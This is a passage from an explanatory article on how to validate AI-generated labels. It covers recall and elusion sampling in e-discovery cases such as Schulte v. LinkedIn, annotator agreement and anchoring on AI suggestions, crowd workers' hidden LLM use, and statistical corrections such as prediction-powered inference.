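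*Pretrial Order No. 9* allowed Uber to apply search terms before TAR, which can also lead to overstated recall. If the search terms capture half of the relevant documents and TAR finds 70% of those, validating only the TAR stage would give a recall of 70%, but ACEDS calculates that recall for the whole process would be 35%.

Other courts have been less specific or have considered different measures. In litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media, a 2024 order required each party only to "take reasonable steps to validate its review process". In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), the court provided a worksheet for estimating how important the missed documents were as well as how many there were. Importance matters because a review with 80% recall may be adequate if it missed only routine emails, but not if it missed the board minutes.

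### How far the two methods differ in practice

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a real collection of more than 300 million. Grossman and Gordon Cormack were among the co-authors. ACEDS lists five of the paper's results.

| Elusion-only recall | Full-population recall | Difference in points |
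|---|---|---|
| 94% | 65% | 29 |
| 91% | 55% | 36 |
| 89% | 69% | 20 |
| 67% | 42% | 25 |
| 40% | 24% | 16 |

ACEDS chose these examples to show the problem, so the typical difference may be smaller. Still, the examples show that a court could not correct an elusion-only figure by subtracting a standard amount. The review with an elusion-only recall of 89% found a larger share of the relevant documents than the reviews with 91% and 94%.

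In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, by Robert Keeling and three co-authors. The study used the same 45,004 opioid documents as Cormack and Grossman's analysis. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the study compared one lawyer, who spent 18 hours using Relativity's LLM tool, aiR for Review, with a team of 24 people, who spent 1,123 hours using Relativity's active learning tool. Cimplifi, which ran the human review, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the team did not know it was taking part in a study.

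One expert then did a blind review of a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection and found 73 relevant. Measured against his decisions, aiR for Review had 88% recall and the human team had 64%, although aiR also marked more irrelevant documents as relevant.

The human team's elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the active learning tool had reported a recall of 100%. The Redgrave authors explain, in a passage that ACEDS quotes, that both figures can be correct. The discard set may have contained hardly any relevant documents, but the reviewers had coded many relevant documents as not relevant, and the software had learned from those mistakes. (ACEDS mistakenly attributes the 64% to aiR for Review in a note that it inserts into the quotation. The passage itself attributes the figure to the human reviewers and their quality control.)

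Both recall figures are imprecise because the sample contained only 73 relevant documents. The 95% intervals run from about 78% to 93% for aiR for Review and from 53% to 74% for the human team. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the study tested only one collection, one definition of relevance and one human team, and its authors accept that the human team's 64% recall does not describe active learning in general.

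Elusion-only sampling can also overstate an LLM's recall. In a sample of 1,000 documents, aiR for Review found about 64 relevant documents and missed nine. Cormack and Grossman reported a precision of 28.6%, so it marked about 224 documents as relevant in total. A team that assumed all 224 labels were correct would calculate a recall of 224 / 233, or 96%, instead of 64 / 73, or 88%.

Some of the expert's decisions may also have been wrong. The researchers showed him aiR's reasons and citations for 151 close calls that he had marked not relevant. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If he was right to change the ten, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that aiR's reasons may instead have led him to make some mistakes, since no second expert reviewed the disagreements. No one tested whether aiR's reasons could also lead him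 to reject documents he had marked relevant.

Many of the people in this debate have commercial interests. Relativity, which sells aiR for Review, distributes the Redgrave paper through *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and describes the study as independent. Keeling presents the findings on Relativity's blog in *Results Are In*. Redgrave Data, a related company, had worked with Relativity on *Beyond the Bar*, an evaluation of early versions of aiR for Review. In Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, Keeling describes creating and testing AI applications, sometimes with vendors. Cimplifi sells document review services. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, works for an e-discovery company and has advised the plaintiffs in the Uber and insulin cases.

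The Redgrave paper took some care to avoid favouring the AI, for example by counting close calls against it. The flaw in elusion-only sampling is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The size of the AI's advantage over human reviewers is less certain, and researchers with no connection to the vendor should repeat the comparison with other review teams.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

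In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn Premium accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and use aiR for Review to classify the roughly 204,444 resulting documents. LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it had used no training set, that aiR made the final relevance decisions, and that people were checking samples "taken from each responsiveness type".

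The plaintiffs asked the court to order LinkedIn to disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people validating the AI's predictions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in an order filed on 1 July 2026. According to Toal and colleagues, she gave two reasons. First, an interim order in the case required a party to disclose only that it intended to use TAR to screen out documents, and LinkedIn had already told the plaintiffs more than that. Second, the plaintiffs wanted "discovery on discovery", which courts allow when there is evidence of a "specific deficiency" but not on "mere speculation", and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

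Beeler also let LinkedIn apply its search strings before using aiR, because she considered it too burdensome to run the tool on everything. The files of just two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings and allowed the plaintiffs to come back if they could not agree. Even a perfect check of aiR's labels would miss any relevant documents that the strings had excluded.

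DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. But the plaintiffs had not challenged that use of AI, and the judge did not question it. The order is therefore only weak evidence that a court would approve LLM review if an opponent contested its accuracy.

Toal and colleagues, lawyers at Paul, Weiss, defend the court's deference. They argue that a producing party knows its own files best, and that a judge should not second-guess its method without concrete evidence of failure. The quality of a search usually has nothing to do with whether the defendant broke the law, and arguing about it costs both sides money. The court also treated AI like any other search method. If using an LLM meant disclosing more than a manual review would, some lawyers would choose manual review even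 where it found fewer documents.

However, an opponent often needs the withheld figures to identify a specific deficiency. A document the AI missed leaves no trace unless another document mentions it or someone outside the company has a copy. ACEDS suggests looking for unexplained gaps in dates, missing reports that other documents cite, and public filings that should have matching internal records, and it expects AI to make such searches cheaper. These methods can uncover particular omissions, but they can't show whether recall was 60% or 90%.

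Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* observes that the plaintiffs were in effect asking for the results of LinkedIn's own quality control. LinkedIn was already sampling each type of AI decision, so disclosing at least some of the results would probably have taken little effort. LinkedIn's description of the check also didn't indicate whether the sample was 20 documents or 3,000.

A day later, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same court took a different approach in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber's reviewers had coded about 10% of documents as relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspected that they were interpreting relevance too narrowly, while Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question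 without data" and ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had coded not relevant when they first trained the TAR software.

Uber objected that its training decisions were confidential legal work. Hixson replied that by the same reasoning, the documents coded relevant would also be confidential, and no party would ever have to produce anything. He refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because Uber had only 11 days left to finish.

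The two rulings don't contradict each other legally. The FTC could point to a low relevance rate and a production it considered suspiciously small, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs could point only to the size of the collection. But the FTC's figures didn't prove a deficiency either. Hixson saw the uncertainty as a reason to order a sample, whereas Beeler saw it as a reason to refuse disclosure. Hixson's solution also lets the opposing party judge the documents for itself. If 10% of the documents that Uber's reviewers rejected were relevant, the FTC could expect to find about 30 relevant documents in its sample.

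Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing at the start on what they will disclose. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties agreed to share their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. In England, a working group is considering whether to add a best-practice guide on AI to the disclosure rules, according to the Law Gazette.

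### What recall and precision do not test

Before the *Schulte* ruling, Peck played the judge in a mock hearing on aiR for Review at the 2026 Legalweek conference and ruled LLM review defensible on the basis of validation statistics. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected that recall and precision measure whether the right documents reached the other side, not whether the AI interpreted them correctly.

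This objection has limited force for relevance decisions. The opposing party receives the documents but not the AI's reasons for selecting them, so a correct label is just as useful even if the AI reasoned poorly. Cameron accepts in *Gen AI TAR* that the usual statistics suit yes-or-no classification.

His objection is much stronger for the summaries, chronologies and explanations of legal privilege that lawyers also generate with LLMs. A summary might omit the one sentence that matters, and there is no answer key to score it against. Citations help a reader check a summary, but Cameron cites Grossman's observation that they show only that the AI looked at the right document, not that it interpreted the document correctly. A firm that has validated its relevance labels still has to check these outputs separately.

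Cameron also objects that the same prompt may produce materially different results an hour later. A recall estimate still holds for the labels the team saved, but an opponent's expert who reruns the prompt may get different labels.

There is also less independent evidence for LLM review than there was for TAR. Before courts accepted TAR, researchers had tested it blind in the TREC Legal Track, a public evaluation programme. Grossman told Cameron's publication that lawyers had deployed LLMs without completing independent validation. The later Redgrave study partly fills this gap, but it relied on one expert and has ties to the vendor.

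### Screening studies for systematic reviews

In a systematic review, researchers search databases for possible studies, screen the titles and abstracts, and then read the full text of those that remain. Traditionally, two people screen each record independently and settle any disagreements. AI can replace one of these people, label every record alone, or rank the records so that people read the most promising ones first.

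Researchers who test screening tools often aim for a recall of 95%, well above the 75% to 85% that lawyers argued over in the Uber cases. Courts weigh completeness against cost, but leaving one large trial out of a systematic review can change its conclusion. The fine-tuned screening model described earlier had a recall of 91%, which is below the 95% target.

If the software ranks the records, the team also needs a rule for when to stop reading. A common one is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, such as 100. This rule is easy to apply, but those 100 records are the ones the software ranked next, not a random sample of those remaining. If the software gives low ranks to studies that use unusual terms, the team may stop before it reaches any of them.

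A more rigorous rule is to draw a random sample of the unread records, but the sample can need to be very large. Suppose a team has found 38 eligible studies and has 5,000 records left. To reach 95% recall, it can't have missed more than two studies. To rule out three or more misses with 95% confidence, it would need to read about 3,160 randomly chosen records from those left and find no eligible studies among them. A team doing a small review can therefore rarely prove that it reached 95% recall without reading most of the collection.

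In 2025 Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews in medicine, issued a joint position statement on AI with three similar organisations. They support the RAISE recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. They hold authors responsible for their reviews regardless of the tools used, and ask for human oversight and full reporting wherever AI makes or suggests judgements. These principles leave authors to decide how many of the excluded records a person should check.

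Published tests of LLMs often omit details that a team would need to make that decision. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that tested LLMs on 440 tasks, such as screening articles and extracting data. They scored the completeness of reporting from 0 to 1. The average was 0.52 overall, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study protocol.

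For all but one of the tasks (99.8%), the researchers did not report locking the test set before they refined the prompt. If the test set wasn't locked, the accuracy figure may come from the same records that shaped the prompt. Some researchers may have locked it without reporting it, but readers cannot tell which ones. Even so, the researchers claimed that the LLM performed better than whatever they compared it with in 64.8% of tasks, and they called it ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications, in 47.5%.

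*Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (Bastounis, Lagojda, Sheppard and three co-authors, 2026) examined a random sample of 188 finished systematic reviews that included a statement about AI use. It concluded that the reviews didn't share enough about their prompts or how people validated the output. Only 42% referred to a protocol registered in advance, where a team could commit to a recall target and a stopping rule before seeing any results.

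The sample could not include reviews with undisclosed AI use, where reporting is presumably worse. In 92% of the sampled reviews, the authors used AI or other automation tools in writing the manuscript. The study therefore provides little evidence about how teams validate AI screening in practice.

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Schulte*, readers of a systematic review can see most of the records if they have access to the same databases, so another team can repeat the search and look for eligible studies that the first team missed. It can do this properly only if the first team publishes its search terms, prompts, model version and the list of records that the AI excluded.

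## Can the human labels used for checking be trusted?

Even without AI, two teams screening the same records would make some different decisions. The result of a validation therefore depends partly on who supplied the reference labels. It also depends on whether those people had already seen the AI's answers.

### Measuring agreement between people

The simplest measure of consistency between human labelers is raw agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way. It can be high by chance, especially if one category is rare.

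| | Lawyer B: relevant | Lawyer B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: relevant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Lawyer A: not relevant | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 documents, but they would agree on most of them even if each lawyer picked ten documents at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the lawyers chose at random, both would say "relevant" for 10% × 10% = 1% of documents and "not relevant" for 90% × 90% = 81%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This value describes their performance better than 90% does, because they agreed on only five of the 15 documents that at least one of them considered relevant. If each had marked half of the documents relevant and still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80.

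Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. In the example, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is about 0.18, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of annotators (the people who assign the labels) and when some labels are missing. It can also treat a small difference on a graded scale as less serious than a large one.

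Both coefficients become unstable when a category is very rare. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recorded what research papers disclosed about their annotators. Hardly any papers gave the annotators' country of origin, and alpha for that item was negative, even though the people recording it rarely disagreed. Researchers should therefore publish raw agreement and the number of items in each category with the coefficient.

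High agreement between annotators shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but not necessarily correctly. Two lawyers who misunderstand the request in the same way will agree on the wrong labels. Low agreement may mean that the annotators were careless, or that the question has more than one reasonable answer, such as whether a joke is offensive.

Careless annotators can make an AI look good by comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for whether an LLM can replace human annotators, and warns that an LLM might pass if researchers compare it with weak annotators who disagree among themselves. Weak annotators are common. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). This raised the cost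 of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93.

### Settling disagreements

A validation usually needs one label per item, so someone has to settle the disagreements, which is called adjudication. A team can take a majority vote, discuss disputed items until everyone agrees, or let another person decide. Kunilovskaya and colleagues combined the last two methods. Two people labelled each item independently and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. The work cost about €6,300 for 41 papers, which contained 72 annotation tasks.

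Adjudicated labels are probably more accurate than one person's first attempt, because discussion catches oversights. But a confident or senior colleague can win a discussion without being right, and the final labels don't show that anyone disagreed. Agreement after adjudication is always 100%, so a team should report the level of agreement from before it.

Some teams leave out the items whose labels people can't settle. Kunilovskaya and colleagues started with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because a third annotator could not resolve how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because the paper was too complex. They then tested LLMs on the remaining 41. The best model may do worse on papers like the ones they dropped, which it would also have to label in a real job.

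### How errors in the reference labels change the results

The effect of a wrong reference label depends on which document has it. The AI in the earlier example marked 4,000 of 100,000 documents as relevant, with a true recall of 83% and a true precision of 75%. The table shows what a team would measure for different kinds of reviewer error, ignoring sampling error.

| Reviewer's errors | Measured recall | Measured precision |
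|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 75% |
| Rejects 10% of relevant documents, at random | 83% | 68% |
| Accepts 1% of irrelevant documents, at random | 66% | 75% |
| Rejects 400 of the 600 relevant documents that the AI missed | 94% | 75% |

Accepting 1% of irrelevant documents does so much damage because the discard set contains 95,400 of them. The reviewer would wrongly call 954 relevant, more than the 600 relevant documents that the AI missed. A second reviewer could check the apparent misses, but if nobody rechecks the other labels, every correction will raise the AI's measured recall. A fairer second check also includes documents on which the first reviewer and the AI agreed, mixed in so that the second reviewer can't tell which are which.

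In the last row, the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes. This could happen if the missed documents use a code name that neither recognises. The comparison then counts those mistakes as correct answers, and a mediocre AI appears excellent.

### When annotators see the AI's labels first

Showing annotators the AI's labels can easily lead them to repeat its mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators, recruited on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants.

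The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose which of 20 themes, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", applied to each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. GPT-4 had labelled the same excerpts beforehand.

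| Condition | What annotators saw | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The excerpt only | 54 |
| Suggestions as text | GPT-4's labels, introduced as "Suggested tags" | 78 |
| Suggestions with disclosure | The same labels, introduced as "Suggested tags from AI" | 79 |
| Pre-highlighted | GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answers | 66 |

In the control condition, the annotators' majority decisions included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given. In the three assisted conditions, they included 81% to 87%, so disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control condition and 28% to 38% in the assisted conditions. The assisted annotators had all read the same suggestions, so a researcher who saw only their results might overestimate how reliable the labels were.

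Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if precision and recall are both perfect and is low if either is low. (The AI in the document example has an F1 of 0.79.) GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of annotators who had read its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the reference labels. The F1 of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

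The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The control group applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's labels as text applied it to 19.

Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the additional time. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they were probably still reading.

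The experiment cannot show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, because no expert labelled the excerpts. The themes were subjective, the annotators were crowd workers, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Specialists might defer less to suggestions, and newer models might make better ones. Even so, if annotators saw a model's suggestions while labelling, scoring that model against their labels partly compares it with its own output.

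### Two studies with smaller effects

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) found much less influence in a small test. An LLM had labelled Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "sad" or "trustworthy". Two annotators corrected its labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with each other and with the LLM was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers hid the LLM's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. They therefore showed the labels again while the annotators checked another 160 texts.

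In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI's diagnoses matched the labels in a public repository only 70% of the time. In the AI session, students recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

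After seeing the AI's answers, the participants changed about 10% of their diagnoses and still disagreed with the AI about a third of the time. Their accuracy against the repository's labels was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the X-rays without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's answers or each other's grades. They settled their disagreements by discussion and judged 23 of the 50 X-rays indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

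Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the repository was wrong and the panel right. The panel members agreed poorly before discussion, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two people) of 0.38 on whether arthritis was present and 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. X-rays with identical sets of individual grades sometimes received different final grades. On the 27 clear X-rays, the repository's labels also showed no significant gain.

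Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 X-rays that the panel could not classify. On these, the AI moved students towards the repository's label in 116 cases and away from it in 26. The AI was trained on the same repository, so it may simply have passed on how borderline cases were labelled there. The gain was also not significant when the researchers counted all 23 as healthy or all 23 as arthritic.

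Differences between the three studies could explain why the AI's influence varied so much. In the Polish study, people largely agreed with the LLM when its labels were hidden, so its suggestions could change few of their answers. The New York annotators disagreed with GPT-4 about most themes, so its suggestions could change many more. The Hungarian students had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and most kept their own. The Polish result is the weakest evidence, since it comes from two people and 40 texts, and the researchers did not publish the size of the drop. None of the studies isolated the effect of initial agreement or of answering first, so they cannot show which mattered more.

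Showing annotators the AI's labels saves time, which is a good reason to do it when correcting a large collection, but not when measuring the AI's accuracy. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 385 documents with the labels visible, and blind review takes 50% longer, reviewing the sample blind adds about six and a half hours.

### When annotators secretly use AI

Hiding the AI's labels from annotators does not help if they ask an AI themselves. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, to summarise medical abstracts. Using a purpose-built text classifier and a record of the workers' keystrokes, they estimated that LLMs had helped produce 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Summarising is slow for people and easy for an LLM, so the estimate is weak evidence about labelling.

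More recent estimates vary widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed people about drones in summer 2025 and flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific for using an LLM in their written answers, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people. The flags were based on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm that any particular answer came from an LLM.

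*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, by time to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The rate did not rise detectably over the period.

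This is the best evidence so far. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do. The figure also covers all kinds of study, so the rate for labelling alone may be different.

An average of 1% is also less reassuring when a validation depends on a few annotators. The heaviest users, 5% of workers, accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. A team that hired five of these 408 workers at random would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of these heavy users. If a reviewer in the document example copied the AI's label for one document in five and judged the rest perfectly, measured recall would rise from 83% to 87% and precision from 75% to 80%.

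Researchers seldom catch AI-assisted submissions. They approved 99.6% of those that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 for which the instructions visibly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not examine. A text detector cannot help with a label such as "relevant", which looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it.

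*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical check that uses only labels. The team has an LLM label the items and groups them by its label. Within each group, the team tests whether two workers' labels match more often on the same item than on different items. Suppose the LLM labels 100 comments harmless. If careful workers tend to label the same 15 harmful, their labels contain information that the LLM's don't. A worker who copies the LLM labels all 100 harmless and scores about zero.

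The method requires several workers per item and an LLM that gives similar answers to the one the workers used. Zhang and colleagues tested it with simulated cheating on real sets of labels. It can identify workers who copy or guess on some items, but may miss someone who works out their own answers and then selectively replaces them with the LLM's. It also can't distinguish honest workers from copiers when the task is so easy that honest workers nearly always agree with the LLM.

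Researchers who detect LLM use in crowd workers' answers do not always exclude those answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers and 44 had noticed LLM use. Of those 44, 57% reported excluding the affected answers, while 14% reported keeping them without special treatment.

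### What published studies leave out

Readers can judge reference labels only if researchers explain how they obtained them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models. The papers described 2,667 annotation tasks.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reported it |
|---|---|
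| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Many papers also left out how much the annotators agreed, how their disagreements were resolved and what they were paid. Papers that used human judgments to evaluate a model's output reported less than those that used them to build a dataset, and the gap lasted throughout the period. A checklist that the field's main conferences introduced in 2022 had no clear effect. Reporting was already improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

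Gemini 3.1 Pro, an LLM, extracted these details from the papers. It matched the adjudicated human labels 79.9% of the time, while two people matched each other 79.2% of the time before adjudication. Individual percentages may therefore be somewhat wrong, particularly for guidelines and expertise, where people often disagreed too. The researchers selected papers by searching for words such as "human evaluation", so reporting across the field may be worse. A missing detail doesn't prove the work was poor, since some researchers train their annotators and never mention it.

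Readers of an AI validation also need to know whether the annotators saw the AI's labels before choosing their own. The phrase "human annotators verified the labels" could describe either procedure, and in the New York experiment GPT-4 scored 0.47 under one procedure and 0.79 under the other.

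## Can a small human sample correct a large set of AI labels?

People often label texts to estimate a total or make a comparison, such as the share of complaints that mention a delay, or whether one party's politicians post more hostile messages than another's. Blind human labels on a random sample can correct such a figure as well as measure the AI's accuracy. The correction can matter even if the AI labels most texts correctly.

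### Why accurate labels can give a wrong answer

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 posts by politicians from each of two parties, and 24% of each party's posts are hostile. An LLM labels 90% of each party's posts correctly, but it makes different mistakes for each party.

| Share of the party's posts | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 24% | 24% |
| Harmless, but labelled hostile | 8% | 2% |
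| Hostile, but labelled harmless | 2% | 8% |
| Labelled hostile in total | 30% | 18% |

The researcher would report a 12-point difference that does not exist. This could happen if the LLM reads party A's blunt style as hostile and misses party B's coded insults. Checking accuracy by party or the overall share of hostile posts, which is correct at 24%, would not reveal the problem. Adding more posts would shrink the margin of error for the difference, which is already only 1.7 points, but would not remove the 12-point error.

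Errors that affect both parties equally don't create a false difference, but they can hide a real one. If the true shares were 30% and 18% and the LLM mislabelled a random tenth of the posts, it would report 34% and 24.4%. The difference would shrink from 12 points to 9.6.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression (a statistical model relating an outcome to other variables) with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Uncorrected labels give valid results only if their errors are random and average zero whatever the values of the other variables, and the researchers consider this rare.

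### How often the conclusion changes

Some researchers use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model or prompt, whether or not anyone intended them. In 2025 they measured the problem by repeating 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 LLMs, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses by comparing how common a label was in two groups of texts, such as texts by men and by women, or texts with and without a certain word. They ran every test once with human labels and once with each set of LLM labels.

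An LLM's labels could produce a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or they could hide or reverse a difference that the human labels showed. The table gives the rates for GPT-4o, for random labels, and for one family of models by size, in billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts).

| Model | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
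|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 31% | 44% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk averages the rate of false differences among hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference and the rate of missed or reversed differences among hypotheses where they showed one. The two kinds of hypothesis therefore count equally, however many there were of each.

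Tests using larger models' labels missed fewer real differences but found nearly as many false ones. A test at the usual 5% level should find a false difference about one time in 20, but with GPT-4o's labels it happened about one time in four. The LLMs' errors followed patterns, and some of these appeared in the test results as real differences in the texts. Random labels rarely produced false differences because they had no such patterns.

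High accuracy didn't always prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk either. The risk was highest for borderline results. When the human labels gave a difference just short of statistical significance, the LLM labels gave a significant one in up to about 70% of cases.

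A dishonest researcher could easily exploit the choice of model and prompt. At least one combination of the 18 models and five to seven prompts per task showed a difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Publishing every combination tried would make such manipulation harder.

Another remedy is to register the prompt and analysis publicly, then run them on an LLM released afterwards, so that the researcher can't choose a combination of prompt, analysis and model by its result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested this with seven configurations that had produced the desired false result on an existing model. On the first eligible model released afterwards, six of the seven no longer produced it. The test was small, and preregistration prevents deliberate selection but not honest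 mistakes.

The replication is also limited because none of its 18 models is among the leading models of 2026, which may make fewer errors. But moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the overall risk by only five points, so researchers shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a chosen keyword rather than testing questions from the original studies. The researchers also treated the result from the human labels as correct, although it was only an estimate.

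### The basic correction

For any text, the human label equals the AI label plus the difference between the two. If 1 means positive and 0 means negative, the difference is −1 where the AI wrongly flagged a text, +1 where it missed one, and 0 where it was right. The same relation holds for averages:

average human label = average AI label + average of (human − AI)

The AI has labelled every text, so the team knows the first average on the right. It can estimate the second from a random sample:

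estimate = AI average over all texts + average of (human − AI) in the sample

Suppose an AI calls 30% of 10,000 texts positive, and a person checks 500 at random.

| | Human: positive | Human: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: positive | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| AI: negative | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The AI wrongly flagged 40 of the 500 texts and missed 10, so the average difference is (10 − 40) / 500, or −6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30% − 6%, or 24%. The AI was 90% accurate but overstated the share of positive texts by a quarter.

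The AI average is exact for these 10,000 texts, so the only uncertainty comes from the differences. They are not zero in 10% of the sample and average −0.06, so their variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.0964 / 500) = 2.7 points

The 500 human labels alone would also give 24%, but with a wider margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500) = 3.7 points

To reach 2.7 points without the AI, a person would have to label about 950 texts.

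The AI labels help by partly correcting for chance differences between the sample and the whole collection. Suppose the sample had happened to contain 160 texts instead of 150 that the AI called positive, with the same 40 false flags and 10 misses. The human labels alone would then give an estimate of 26%. The corrected estimate would still be 24%, because the team knows that the AI called 30% of the whole collection positive.

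Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They note that the version for averages is established in survey research as the difference estimator. Their formula also covers texts that are themselves a sample from a larger population. For these, it adds the variance of the AI labels divided by the number of labels, which widens the margin in the example from 2.7 to 2.9 points.

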